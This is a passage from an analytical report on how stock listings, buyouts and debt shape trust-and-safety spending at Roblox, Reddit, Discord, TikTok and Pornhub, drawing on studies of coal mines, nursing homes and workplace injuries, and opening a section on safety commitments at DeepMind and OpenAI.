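| 2025 | $1,153m | up 26% | 24% |

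The line more than doubled in dollars in four years, but as a share of revenue it rose after the listing and then fell back to where it started. Ball's *Roblox is Already the Biggest Game In The World* puts the six-year average at about 29% of revenue, so the years after the listing were not very unusual.

Most of this money pays for data centres and other technical infrastructure. Roblox attributed $165m of the $233m increase in 2022 to infrastructure, $89m of the $189m increase in 2023, and $186m of the $238m increase in 2025. That is about two-thirds of the combined increase in those three years. The only amount Roblox tied to moderation was a $24m increase in 2023, which also included customer support.

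Data centres and an extra $47.5m for personnel accounted for all but about $4m of the 2025 increase. The remaining $4m covers the rise in all other costs, which probably include the outside firms that supply moderators. Roblox said that AI had reduced its moderation and customer support costs "in recent periods". Daily users rose by 53%, to 127 million, so if moderation and support costs had stayed flat, they would have fallen by about a third per user.

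Roblox's revenue lags its sales because the company spreads most purchases over the 27 months it expects a paying user to stay. Bookings count sales when they happen, so they are a better measure here. The combined line fell from 21% of bookings in 2024 to 17% in 2025.

Some of Roblox's safety-related spending probably appears elsewhere in its accounts. Professional fees, for example, rose by $54m in 2025, mainly because of litigation. That is more than twice the only increase that Roblox has attributed to moderation and support.

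In Roblox's *Strong year over year growth in Daily Active Users*, the finance chief said that the company's 2022 investments in infrastructure and trust and safety came largely out of operating cash flow. The direct listing didn't pay for that year's growth, though Roblox did borrow almost $1bn in October 2021, which may have been easier as a listed company. The interest costs it about $41m a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue, so the debt gives it little reason to cut spending.

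### The short seller's accusation

On 8 October 2024 Hindenburg Research, a short seller that has since closed, published a report accusing Roblox of inflating its user numbers and leaving children exposed to sexual predators. Hindenburg also claimed that management was cutting trust and safety costs to please investors, citing a 2% fall in those costs in the second quarter of 2024. Roblox rejected the report as misleading and noted that Hindenburg stood to profit if Roblox's share price fell.

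The 2% figure can only have come from the combined line, so it can't show that Roblox cut safety spending, because a cheaper hosting contract would have had the same effect. For the same reason, Roblox can't use its accounts to prove that it spent more on safety.

Hindenburg's claim about the pressure on costs had better support. Roblox told investors in its annual report for 2023 that it would moderate its infrastructure investment and slow its hiring. In 2024, the combined line grew by 4%, or 2% without a one-off charge for software, while revenue grew by 29%. On the call about that year's results, four months after Hindenburg's report, Roblox presented the 2% rise as a sign of its diligence on costs.

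None of this shows that children were less safe. If software found more abuse at lower cost, spending a smaller share of revenue on safety would be good news. Roblox says that AI improved its safety systems, but it doesn't tell investors how much abuse the systems miss.

### Lawsuits and age checks

Nevada's attorney general opened a confidential investigation into Roblox around 1 November 2024, about three weeks after Hindenburg's report. Louisiana sued the company in August 2025, and Kentucky and Texas sued before the end of the year. Many families also sued.

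Roblox began checking users' ages in the last quarter of 2025. Since January 2026, users have had to pass an age check before they can chat, wherever the platform offers chat. Roblox estimates a user's age from an image of their face, verifies an identity document or accepts information from a parent. Users can then chat only with people of a similar age or with contacts they have marked as trusted. Roblox told investors that no other platform with more than 100 million daily users had done this.

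In the Nevada Attorney General's *Consent Judgment* (2026), filed in April, Roblox acknowledges that it made many of the previous year's changes "as a direct result of" its talks with the attorney general, though it denies any wrongdoing. The wording was negotiated, and elected officials like to take credit, so it may overstate Nevada's role. Other states and countries were pressing for similar changes. But these were all legal pressures, and there is no sign that shareholders asked for age checks.

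The Nevada judgment requires Roblox, for six years, to check the age of everyone who uses chat, refrain from encrypting minors' messages and use AI to look for grooming. Roblox must also provide "adequate staffing" of the teams that review suspected child abuse material. That requirement is hardly firmer than MySpace's 2008 promise of "more staff and/or resources", but the enforcement is stronger. An executive must certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and an outside assessor approved by the attorney general must look for gaps. If Roblox gives another state better protections in the next four years, Nevada can claim them too. The judgment also binds any successor company, so a buyer could not discard these duties.

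The direct cost to Roblox is $12.5m, less than one day's revenue. It will pay Nevada $10m in three instalments, plus $1m for a public awareness campaign and $1.5m for an employee who helps local police with their requests.

### What the age checks may have cost

The larger cost is lost business. In the third quarter of 2026, Roblox's bookings fell 12% to $1.7bn, and its shares fell 19% in after-hours trading, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox shares fall as it beats billings guidance but growth stalls* (2026). TSOH Investment Research noted in *Roblox* (2026) that daily users had fallen year on year for the first time and that bookings had never fallen so steeply.

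Mobilegamer.biz reports that the new safety and moderation tools damaged engagement, but it gives two other reasons for the poor quarter. Roblox was being compared with the record it set in 2025, when two games became enormous hits, and it had changed its recommendations to favour games that keep players for longer over those that earn money quickly. Roblox had warned in its annual report that safety changes had affected engagement and bookings and might do so again, but it did not say by how much.

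The 12% drop is worth about $230m in a single quarter. If the safety changes caused a tenth of it, they cost Roblox $23m, nearly twice the Nevada settlement. This cost is not in the infrastructure and trust and safety line. A company can therefore make a large sacrifice for safety while its reported safety spending stays flat, and its reported spending can also rise when it sacrifices little.

Facebook carried on hiring safety staff after a similar fall in its share price in 2018, and Baszucki has enough shareholder votes to do the same at Roblox. Cutting back would be harder for him than it would have been for Mark Zuckerberg, because dropping age checks for chat would breach the Nevada judgment. In August 2026 the stock market valued Roblox at about $24bn, less than private investors had before the listing. TSOH Investment Research expected it to be worth much more eventually, but warned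 that investors didn't know how management would respond to poor results.

Of the four explanations for changes in safety spending, scandals and regulation best fit Roblox. The company introduced its strictest measures only after five years of public ownership, following investigations and lawsuits. Founder control probably helped, since a chief executive with less control might have hesitated to put growth at risk. Earnings pressure may explain why the combined line for infrastructure and trust and safety grew so slowly in 2024. Roblox offers little support for the idea that listing itself raises safety spending, because the growth in 2022 went mainly into data centres.

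### Reddit's volunteers

Reddit has more than 100,000 active discussion communities, and volunteers write and enforce most of the rules in them. Reddit's staff enforce a shorter set of rules for the whole site. Safety spending at Reddit is therefore hard to measure, because the company doesn't pay most of the people who do the work.

Reddit's IPO filing listed 60,000 daily active volunteer moderators in December 2023 and 2,013 full-time employees, according to Deccan Herald's *Reddit's biggest risk is its reliance on unpredictable users*. Reddit therefore had one moderator for about every 1,200 daily users. Facebook had one paid reviewer for every 160,000 users in 2020, but most of Reddit's volunteers presumably work much less than a full day. The filing included no earlier count, so investors couldn't tell whether the number of moderators was rising or falling before the listing. Reddit's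 income statement also has no line for safety, not even one that combines it with other costs, as Roblox's does.

Estimates of the value of the volunteers' work vary widely. The columnist in Deccan Herald multiplied 60,000 moderators by a salary of $50,000 and got $3bn a year, almost four times Reddit's 2023 revenue. This treats every volunteer as a full-time worker. Li, Hecht and Chancellor used moderators' activity logs to estimate in 2022 that Reddit's volunteers together worked at least 466 hours a day, worth about $3.4m a year at $20 an hour. Their figure is a minimum because logs miss the time moderators spend reading posts and arguing with each other. If each of the 60,000 moderators worked half an hour a day at the same wage, their work would cost $219m a year, or about 27% of 2023 revenue. Paying that would have made Reddit's losses much larger.

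Volunteer moderators can also stop working. In June 2023 they closed thousands of communities to protest new charges for developers who used Reddit's data, and Reddit listed the protest among the risks in its IPO filing. The investor Julian Klymochko told reporters that relying on volunteers was unsustainable under the scrutiny a listed company faces. He predicted that Reddit would need to invest heavily in trust and safety, with a "dramatic" rise in expenses, according to The Express Tribune.

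No such rise is visible. Reddit's workforce grew by about a tenth in 2024, to roughly 2,200, while its revenue grew by 62%, and the company has since become profitable. Some of the new employees may well work on safety, but there are too few of them to replace 60,000 volunteers. Since the listing, Reddit has continued to warn in its filings that its approach to moderation "depends on users who volunteer".

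Reddit did share a little of the listing's gains with its volunteers. It set aside 8% of the IPO shares for moderators and other users, according to Axios' *Reddit CFO says "tens of thousands" of users bought IPO shares* (2024). They had to buy the shares at the offer price, and some friends and relatives of staff could buy from the same pool. The shares rose 48% on the first day, so the pool, worth about $60m at the offer price, gained about $29m. Divided among tens of thousands of people, that was a one-time gain of at most a few thousand dollars each, available only to those with money to invest.

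In September 2024, six months after listing, Reddit began requiring moderators to get its permission before making a public community private. This removed the tactic moderators had used in their 2023 protest. A company that reports quarterly results has an obvious reason to want that, although Reddit would have had much the same reason while preparing to list.

Reddit prepared for its IPO for long enough that any effect on safety spending had time to appear. It first filed in late 2021, and its finance chief told Axios that it had rehearsed earnings calls with its banks for eight quarters. Nothing published shows whether it enlarged its safety team in those years. The clearest new safety measure since the listing was required by law. In July 2025 Reddit began checking the ages of British users who wanted to see adult material, to comply with Britain's Online Safety Act. This supports the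 regulatory explanation too, though one measure in one country is weak evidence. Reddit's case doesn't support the view that a listing leads to cuts, but Reddit had little to cut because volunteers do most of its moderation.

### Discord waits to list

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, may provide a better test. It filed confidentially for an IPO and had more than 200 million monthly users, according to Bloomberg's *Chat Platform Discord Is Said to File Confidentially for IPO* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said in January that the company might still decide not to list. By early December 2026 Discord did not appear to have listed or published its registration document. US rules let companies keep drafts private until shortly before they start selling shares, so its risk factors and staffing remain unknown.

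Discord's chief executive at the time, Jason Citron, told the US Senate in January 2024 that more than 15% of employees worked on trust and safety, which provides a baseline for later comparison. That same month the company laid off 17% of its staff but didn't say how many of them had worked on safety.

A month after news of its IPO filing, Discord announced that it would restrict accounts worldwide unless users verified their age with a face scan or an identity document (The Deep Dive, *Discord Submits Confidential IPO Filing, Sources Say*, related news). Many users objected, partly because hackers had obtained identity documents from one of Discord's suppliers in 2025, and the company postponed the change.

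This is consistent with a company strengthening its safety measures before inviting scrutiny from investors. But Discord was already checking ages in Britain and Australia under legal pressure, and it faced lawsuits. In the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Sues Online Platform Discord*, the state accuses the company of putting growth before safety and having no age verification. Discord might have made the same announcement without planning an IPO. Its S-1, if published, should help separate these motives, particularly if it gives safety staffing for several years before the filing.

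### Who moderates TikTok in the US

A 2024 US law required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to give up control of the American service or see it banned. To comply, the parties set up a joint venture on 22 January 2026. According to LexisNexis, ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the legal limit of 20%, while the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi AI investment fund MGX took 15% each. Smaller investors hold the rest.

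The venture decides trust and safety policy and moderates content for American users. It also oversees transparency reports and third-party certification, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC established in compliance with the Executive Order*. Its chief executive, Adam Presser, used to run operations and trust and safety at TikTok. According to Silver Lake, most of the board's seven members are American, and TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, has one of the seats.

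TikTok's global business kept advertising, marketing and e-commerce in the US, whereas at the other platforms in this history the same management sells the advertisements and pays the moderators. This split could protect moderation, since the people who write the rules don't have a sales target. It could also weaken moderation, because if looser rules drove advertisers away, much of the loss might fall on the global business rather than the venture. Without its own advertising sales, the venture also depends on somebody else for its moderation budget. The published terms don't explain how the two sides share revenue and costs, so it is hard to say which effect is stronger.

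Outsiders also don't seem to know how many people moderate TikTok in the US. The venture grew out of a unit called TikTok U.S. Data Security, so it presumably started with that unit's staff. It doesn't seem to have published a count of moderators since. The DSA requires one in Europe, but no US law does. TikTok's moderator layoffs in Europe and Asia happened before the venture existed and under different management, so they are weak evidence of what it plans to do.

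Early arguments about the venture were mostly about the political direction of its moderation, and hardly at all about how much moderation cost. Within days of the deal, users complained that TikTok was suppressing videos critical of the Trump administration, and some pointed to Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman and an ally of the president. TikTok blamed technical faults after a power failure at a data centre. Nobody has shown that the new owners ordered any suppression.

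In principle, TikTok is a good test of the view that control determines safety spending, because the investors replaced the owner but kept the product. No single investor holds as much as a fifth of the venture. Without staffing figures from before and after January 2026, however, it is impossible to tell whether the change of control affected spending. So far, the case supports only the narrower point that a government can decide who controls a platform's moderation without setting a standard for how much moderation there should be.

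### Pornhub before and after its sale

Pornhub made its largest safety changes more than two years before its sale. In December 2020 Nicholas Kristof of The New York Times reported that the site carried videos of child abuse and rape. A moderator told him that about 80 people worldwide reviewed material for all the sites owned by MindGeek, Pornhub's parent company. Users were uploading 1.36 million hours of video a year to Pornhub alone. That is more than 300 hours a week for each moderator, so they could not have watched most videos in full.

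Within days, Pornhub announced a ban on uploads by unverified users and, shortly afterwards, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the site. The card companies had already been reviewing their relationship with Pornhub when it announced the ban. After they withdrew, Pornhub removed about 10 million videos, most of its library.

Ethical Capital Partners, a Canadian private equity firm, bought MindGeek for an undisclosed price in March 2023 and renamed it Aylo that August. The table lists the main measures before and after the sale.

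| Date | Measure | Main outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Pornhub lets only verified users upload and removes about 10 million videos | Press reports, Visa and Mastercard |
| 2021 | Pornhub publishes its first transparency report | Press reports, Canadian parliamentary hearings |
| March 2023 | **Ethical Capital Partners buys MindGeek** | |
| December 2023 | Aylo accepts an independent monitor for three years | US federal prosecutors |
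| 2024 | Pornhub demands proof of identity and consent for everyone in new videos | Card companies' standards, a Canadian privacy inquiry |
| September 2025 | Aylo agrees to a wider safety programme with outside audits | US Federal Trade Commission and the state of Utah |

MindGeek's chief executive and chief operating officer resigned in June 2022. The next month, a federal judge in California allowed a woman's lawsuit against Visa to proceed over a video of her that MindGeek had hosted when she was a child. Visa and Mastercard responded by suspending payments for advertisements through MindGeek's advertising business. The company's buyer in 2023 therefore took on a business that had lost its main payment partners and faced years of litigation.

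The agreement with prosecutors covered conduct before the sale. MindGeek had taken money from the operators of GirlsDoPorn, who tricked and coerced women into making videos, and Aylo agreed to pay more than $1.8m and to compensate victims. Any owner would have had to settle that case. The 2024 consent rule is the change most likely to have been the new owner's choice, and it made Pornhub stricter than many of its competitors. But since October 2021 Mastercard had required banks that serve adult sites to ensure that the sites met much the same standard, so an owner who hoped to win back card payments had a clear commercial reason to comply.

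Aylo was less willing to check its viewers' ages. Louisiana began requiring age checks in January 2023, shortly before the sale, and Pornhub complied. The company later said its traffic there had fallen by about 80%. When other states passed similar laws, it blocked their residents instead, starting with Utah in May 2023. Aylo argues that checks by individual sites drive people to competitors that ignore the law, and that phones and computers should verify age. The argument has some force, and it also suits a company that would lose most of its audience by checking ages on its own sites. Like Roblox, Aylo found that losing users to an age check can hurt a company far more than the spending on staff or software.

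The number of moderators Aylo employed before and after the sale is unknown, because Kristof's figure of 80 came from one person's estimate and the company never published a comparable count. The terms of the purchase are also private, so this case can't show how buyout debt affects a safety budget. But it shows that a private equity purchase need not lead to a retreat on safety, at least while prosecutors are monitoring the company and card companies can still refuse to process its payments. Pornhub fits the explanation based on scandals and regulation more closely than any other platform here, though two payment companies acted as its most effective regulators in 2020.

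## What studies of other industries find about listings, buyouts and activist investors

This history covers few platforms, and their owners did not list or sell them at random. Economists have studied similar events in other industries, where they can compare hundreds of companies and count injuries, deaths or product recalls. The results are mixed. Workplace injuries fell by 11–15% after private equity firms bought listed US companies, but private equity ownership of nursing homes raised patients' death rate by about 10%. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the owner gains from safety, who can observe it and who pays for the harm.

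### How to separate a listing from the kind of company that lists

Companies tend to list when they are doing unusually well. If their research gets worse afterwards, the listing may have damaged it, or they may have already passed their peak. Bernstein (2011), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, found a way to tell these two explanations apart.

The study started with companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003 and were producing patents. Of these, 1,488 listed, while 323 withdrew and stayed private. All had wanted to list at a similar stage of growth, so the companies that withdrew are a better comparison than private companies in general. But those that withdrew may also have been weaker companies that investors didn't want.

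Bernstein therefore used the part of the decision to list that depended on luck. After filing, a company spends several months finding buyers for its shares, and it may withdraw if the stock market falls. In the two months after filing, the technology-heavy NASDAQ index rose by an average of 3% for companies that went on to list and fell by 6% for those that withdrew. Companies that faced a sharp fall were otherwise broadly similar to those that filed in the same year and avoided one.

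A simplified version of Bernstein's example, with invented numbers, shows how this helps. Equal numbers of strong, middling and weak companies file for an IPO. Their later research would score 130, 100 and 70 respectively if they stayed private, and listing lowers any company's score by 40. Strong companies always list, weak ones always withdraw, and middling ones list only if the market rises.

| Company | Market rises | Market falls |
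|---|---|---|
| Strong | lists, scores 90 | lists, scores 90 |
| Middling | lists, scores 60 | withdraws, scores 100 |
| Weak | withdraws, scores 70 | withdraws, scores 70 |
| Average score | 73.3 | 86.7 |
| Share that lists | two-thirds | one-third |

Better companies are more likely to list, so comparing all the listed companies with all the withdrawn ones would miss the damage that listing does. Both groups score 80 on average, which would suggest that listing does no harm.

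Comparing the two columns gives the right answer. A rising market lowers the average score by 13.3 points, and it can do so only by causing an extra third of companies to list. Listing therefore lowers the score of each of those companies by 13.3 divided by one-third, or 40 points.

Bernstein's real data followed the same pattern. The simple comparison showed almost no difference between listed and withdrawn companies. When he used the market's movements instead, he found that listing reduced citations per patent, a common measure of a patent's importance, by about 44% over the next five years. He found no clear change in the number of patents.

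This method works only if the market's movements in those two months affect later research solely by changing which companies list. As a check, Bernstein looked at market movements in the two months after each company had decided, when they could no longer change the decision. These later movements did not predict the quality of the company's research.

The estimate describes only companies like the middling ones in the example, which a bad market could deter from listing. Facebook would probably have listed in almost any market, so the result may not apply to it. Samples of withdrawn companies can also be small, even though about a fifth of US IPO filings end in withdrawal. *The Impact of IPOs on Workers* (Baghai, Silva and Soares, 2025) used the same kind of comparison for 153 Swedish companies that had filed for IPOs, and only 43 of them had withdrawn.

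Patents don't measure safety, but safety work, like ambitious research, costs money this quarter and may not show a benefit for years. Bernstein (2017), in *Innovator's Dilemma*, also reports two findings relevant to safety teams. Inventors were about 18% more likely to leave after a listing, perhaps because they could now sell their shares. Research quality fell by less where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had more protection from investors. This supports the idea that founder control can protect long-term work, although companies that give one person both jobs may differ in other ways.

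Going public may also change the attitudes of employees other than inventors. *The Hidden Cost of Going Public* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes an analysis of 3.7 million reviews that employees posted on the website Glassdoor between 2008 and 2022, which found that satisfaction fell significantly after IPOs. People choose whether to post reviews, so this is weaker evidence than Bernstein's, but it suggests that a company could lose experienced safety staff after listing without cutting any jobs.

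### Accidents at listed companies

In *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, Gilje and Wittry (2021) studied safety in 4,257 US coal mines. They compared the same mine under private and listed owners, which largely rules out differences in geology or mining method. Under listed owners, inspectors recorded 57% more violations that they considered unlikely to cause an accident. Violations that they considered more likely to cause one did not clearly increase. But the gap between listed and private owners was widest for violations that could have the most severe consequences.

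Miner deaths also rose by about 0.1 per mine per year, more than four times the average rate in the sample. Output per hour rose by 13%, and the mines with the largest productivity gains had the largest increases in violations. It looks as if managers accepted a higher risk of rare but serious accidents to produce more coal, and some of those accidents eventually happened.

The extra output was worth up to $3.2m a year to the average mine, if wages and hours stayed the same. The average company paid less than $120,000 a year in safety fines across all its mines. A manager who considered only these two figures would have had little reason to slow production.

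The increases in violations and productivity occurred only in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry suggest that a private owner can tell when low prices are to blame for poor profits, while scattered shareholders may blame the manager. Similarly, Meta and Match Group had been listed for years when they cut safety staff, and they made the cuts after their share prices collapsed.

Gilje and Wittry had nothing like the chance market movements that Bernstein used, so they could not rule out that listed companies bought mines they already planned to run harder. Violations were not rising significantly before the ownership changed, which makes this less likely. The exact size of the increase in deaths is uncertain, because only 68 of the 1,411 parent companies were ever listed and the sample contains fewer than 500 deaths.

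*Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (Liang, Qi and colleagues, 2022), a broader comparison, found the opposite, that listed companies had fewer injuries than similar private ones. It used records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Before any adjustment for other differences, the listed companies had 7.9 injuries per 100 employees and the private companies 8.4, according to the paper's online appendix.

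Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to scrutiny. Reporters wrote more about safety problems at listed companies, and regulators inspected them more often outside the normal schedule and imposed larger penalties. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones, as one would expect if press attention had been keeping them down. The study's main weakness is that listed and private companies differ in many ways, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they can measure.

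Inspections may explain why coal is different. Federal inspectors must visit every underground coal mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, whoever owns it. A stock market listing may therefore add little scrutiny, though it increases the pressure for profit. OSHA inspects most workplaces only occasionally, so in other industries a listing can bring scrutiny that a private company would have escaped.

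Disclosure seems to improve safety even in coal mining. Gilje and Wittry cite a 2017 study by Christensen and others of a US law that made listed companies include mine safety records in their financial reports. Safety improved at the affected mines, and output per worker fell. Inspectors already had these records, so the improvement probably came from showing the records to investors.

### Earnings forecasts

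Some listed companies are under more pressure than others at any given time. In 2005 eBay's shares fell 22% after it missed analysts' earnings forecast for the previous quarter by one cent per share, according to *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). A manager who expects to fall just short of a forecast has a strong reason to find savings quickly.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether such savings hurt workers. They combined earnings data for 868 companies with OSHA injury records for 2002 to 2011, according to a summary reposted by Metroforensics (2017). About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or barely beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed it or beat it comfortably, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may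 undermine safety*. After adjusting for other factors, Caskey and Ozel put the difference at 5–15%.

Workloads rose at the same companies, and they made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which managers can postpone without stopping production. On a platform, that could include safety engineering. Barely beating a forecast doesn't prove that managers cut anything to do it, so some of these companies may just have been busy, with more overtime and more accidents. Because every company in the sample was listed, the study can't show whether private companies do better.

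Analysts, who produce these forecasts, may also make companies safer. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2022) found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries. Managers at those companies were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. These results are compatible with Caskey and Ozel's, because regular questions from analysts could encourage safe habits, while a forecast that a company would otherwise narrowly miss encourages shortcuts.

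### Private equity buyouts

Private equity firms buy companies with investors' money and a lot of debt, and usually try to sell them at a profit within several years. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that these buyouts generally made US workplaces safer, although one might expect such owners to cut safety spending.

Researchers linked government injury surveys to 244 listed companies that private equity firms bought between 1997 and 2007. They compared each factory, warehouse or shop with up to five others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before the buyout to four years after it. The annual injury rate fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees, from 6.7 before the buyout. The improvement appeared in the second year, about when one would expect new working practices to take effect.

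After companies changed owners, OSHA became 22–29% less likely to find a serious violation in unannounced inspections. Companies report their own injuries, but this result suggests that reported injuries didn't fall just because the new owners hid more of them.

Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more data, supervised operations more closely and sometimes made safety an explicit goal. A former private equity executive said that owners sometimes planned for lower earnings in the first two years, which a listed company could not easily do. Injuries fell most at companies that many analysts had followed and whose shareholders had traded often. Injuries did not fall at companies that were already private before the buyout, although that sample was small. Less pressure from short-term investors may therefore explain part of the improvement.

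Companies whose injury rates fell furthest were also more likely to return to the stock market through an IPO, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell. Good managers could have caused both, so this doesn't prove that safety itself raised the sale price.

The main weakness is that private equity firms choose which companies to buy, and they may have picked ones where better management would have reduced injuries under any owner. The comparison also includes only sites that the government happened to survey both before and after the buyout.

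Workplace safety improved after the buyouts even though the average site lost about 13% of its staff. The cuts were larger at sites with few injuries, which suggests that the buyers mostly dismissed office workers. One retailer, Garden Ridge Pottery, reduced its administrative staff from 350 to 60. A platform's new owner may see trust and safety staff as office workers too, so the safety improvements in factories give little reason to expect that those staff would keep their jobs.

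The results for nursing homes were much worse. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) compared homes before and after private equity firms bought them. According to Penn LDI, a health research institute, the study used national data for 2000 to 2017 and could separate the effects of private equity from those of ordinary for-profit ownership and chain membership.

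Homes admitted healthier patients after the purchase, which would make the new owners look better than they were. To allow for this, the researchers used the distance between patients and homes. People tend to choose a home nearby, so distance affects where they go but should have little to do with how ill they are.

Private equity ownership of nursing homes raised the short-term death rate of patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, by 10%, according to a 2021 paper by Gupta, Howell and colleagues. They attribute 20,150 deaths over 12 years to this ownership. A later version, *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, estimates the increase at 11% and reports fewer nursing staff and poorer compliance with care standards. The estimate applies to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, so it may not hold for everyone. As with other buyouts,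 the buyers may also have picked homes that were about to change anyway.

Constantine Yannelis, one of the researchers, told Quartz that nursing homes have little incentive to provide better care or even to keep patients alive. The homes' profit margins are only 1–2% a year, according to Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates*. An owner who wants a high return therefore has to make changes, and nurses are a large expense.

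### Debt and activist investors

Debt seems to make products and workplaces more dangerous. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that US companies with more debt had more frequent and more serious product recalls.

A badly run company might have both high debt and faulty products, so Kini and colleagues also studied two shocks that reduced cash flow across whole industries. The more indebted companies had more recalls after these shocks. Mismanagement at any one company could not have caused the shocks, so debt is a more convincing explanation for the difference. However, recalls are an imperfect measure because they count only the defects that somebody found and acted on. If indebted companies also put off expensive recalls, the true effect of debt is larger than the measured one.

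Cohn and colleagues found some support for this in the buyouts they studied. Injuries fell by less where the buyer used more debt, though they had debt figures for only some of the companies. On average, better management outweighed the effect of the debt. Twitter's new owner also used heavy debt to take the company private, but he dismissed most of the engineers who could have improved its safety systems.

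Evidence about activist investors is less direct. A 2015 study by Brav, Jiang and Kim, which Cohn and colleagues cite, found that productivity improved after activist campaigns, much as it does after buyouts. Higher productivity is weak evidence about safety, because output per hour also rose in the coal mines where more workers died, while buyouts of listed companies reduced injuries.

If an activist investor finds real waste, safety may not suffer. The findings on forecasts and debt suggest that safety is at greater risk when the campaign leaves managers with a profit target they can barely reach or makes the company borrow to buy back shares. Starboard asked Match Group to cut costs and buy back shares, though Match had dismantled its central safety team before that campaign.

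### When a new owner has reason to protect safety

The table compares four of these settings. The last two columns are a rough interpretation, not something the researchers measured.

| Setting | Result | Who could observe safety | Who paid for most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies after buyouts | Injuries fell 11–15% | Managers, inspectors and possible buyers | Workers and the company |
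| Restaurants after buyouts | Health ratings improved | Inspectors and often customers | Customers and the restaurant |
| Nursing homes after buyouts | Deaths rose 10–11% | Inspectors, but patients only with difficulty | Patients |
| Coal mines under listed owners | Deaths rose sharply | Inspectors, but shareholders only with difficulty | Miners |

The restaurant result comes from a 2016 study by Bernstein and Sheen, which Cohn and colleagues cite. A restaurant with a poor health rating can lose customers within days. But a nursing home patient may be too ill to judge the care or move elsewhere, and the government often pays the bill.

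Owners have more reason to prevent harm that costs them money. An injury in a factory can stop production, raise insurance premiums and lead to a fine. Claire Liang argues in Georgetown McDonough's *Office Hours* that the company still doesn't pay the full cost, so workers need the press and regulators as well as the labour market to protect them.

Cost alone can't explain everything, because injuries are expensive for coal companies too. In coal, the extra output may have brought in more money than the injuries cost. An owner who gains from safety can still gain more from taking risks, especially when prices are falling and investors are impatient.

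Most moderation looks more like nursing care than restaurant hygiene. Users can't see how many reports await review or how often a platform lets banned people return. US law shields platforms from much of the liability for what users publish, and the people most harmed by poor moderation may not be paying customers, or customers at all. Left to itself, a new owner under financial pressure would therefore have reason to cut the safety work that outsiders can't observe.

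Advertisers and payment companies can push platforms to act on safety because they can withdraw money quickly. Facebook reversed its position on pages joking about rape when advertisers threatened to leave, and Pornhub removed most of its videos after card companies stopped processing its payments. Match Group had no comparable customer watching how it handled reports of rape, and survivors of assaults sued it years later.

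This explanation comes from comparing existing studies of very different industries, none of which tested these conditions against each other. It also assumes that owners respond mainly to money, but Musk kept loosening X's rules while advertisers were leaving.

Testing this properly on platforms would require a count of harm that doesn't depend on how hard each company looks for it. Such a count exists for coal mines, which must report every death to a regulator, but platforms mostly report only the violations they have caught.

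## 2014 to 2025: the sale of DeepMind and the restructuring of OpenAI

When DeepMind, a London AI research company, sold itself to Google in 2014, it obtained promises about ethics and control. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, made promises each time it changed its structure to raise money. Both kept employing safety researchers, and at DeepMind their number grew. But most of the promises were about who would make decisions, with very few about spending. OpenAI once promised a specific amount, a fifth of its computing power, but according to people familiar with the work, it delivered far less.

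### What safety costs an AI developer

AI developers do some of the same safety work as platforms, because they have to stop users from committing fraud or building weapons with their models. But much of their safety spending comes before a model has any users. Researchers need computing power for experiments on alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers intend. Testers look for dangerous abilities, and the company may postpone a release until they finish or until engineers fix the problems they found.

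Take an invented developer whose next model will earn it $200m a month:

| Safety cost | Amount | Where it appears in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 200 researchers and engineers at $1m each | $200m | Research and development |
| 5% of a $4bn budget for research computing | $200m | Research and development |
| Outside testers | $10m | Research and development, or administration |
| Releasing the model a month later | $200m | Nowhere |

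The company gives up $610m for safety if it can't make up for the lost month later. Of this, $410m is part of its research costs, and an investor can't separate it from the rest. The other $200m is money the company never earned, so even its own accountants don't record it.

Computing power also differs from wages because a chip that runs a safety experiment could be training or running a product instead. When chips are scarce, a safety team competes with product teams for them, and managers can weaken the safety team by giving it fewer chips, without dismissing anyone.

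Some research serves both safety and product development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on this technique, which later helped turn OpenAI's language models into ChatGPT. A developer that counts such work as safety can report a very large safety budget.

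The most useful measures are probably the size of named safety teams, their share of computing power, and the time between the end of a model's training and its release. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI published any of these regularly between 2014 and 2025, so most of the evidence comes from reporters and former employees.

### DeepMind's agreement with Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400m to $650m. DeepMind's founders asked Google to set up an ethics board and to keep their technology out of military use. Five years later 1843, a magazine published by The Economist, revealed a further contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to 9to5Google, which summarised the article, the two companies signed it in the year before the purchase, and it prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. The ethics board would also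 have sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built, meaning a system about as capable as a person at most tasks.

Few acquired companies get terms like these. But the contract has never become public, and the account of it relies on an unnamed person familiar with the deal. Google and DeepMind would not say who sat on the ethics board, though all three founders were rumoured to be members. The board's main power covered a technology that did not exist yet, so Google gave up nothing in 2014 by granting that power.

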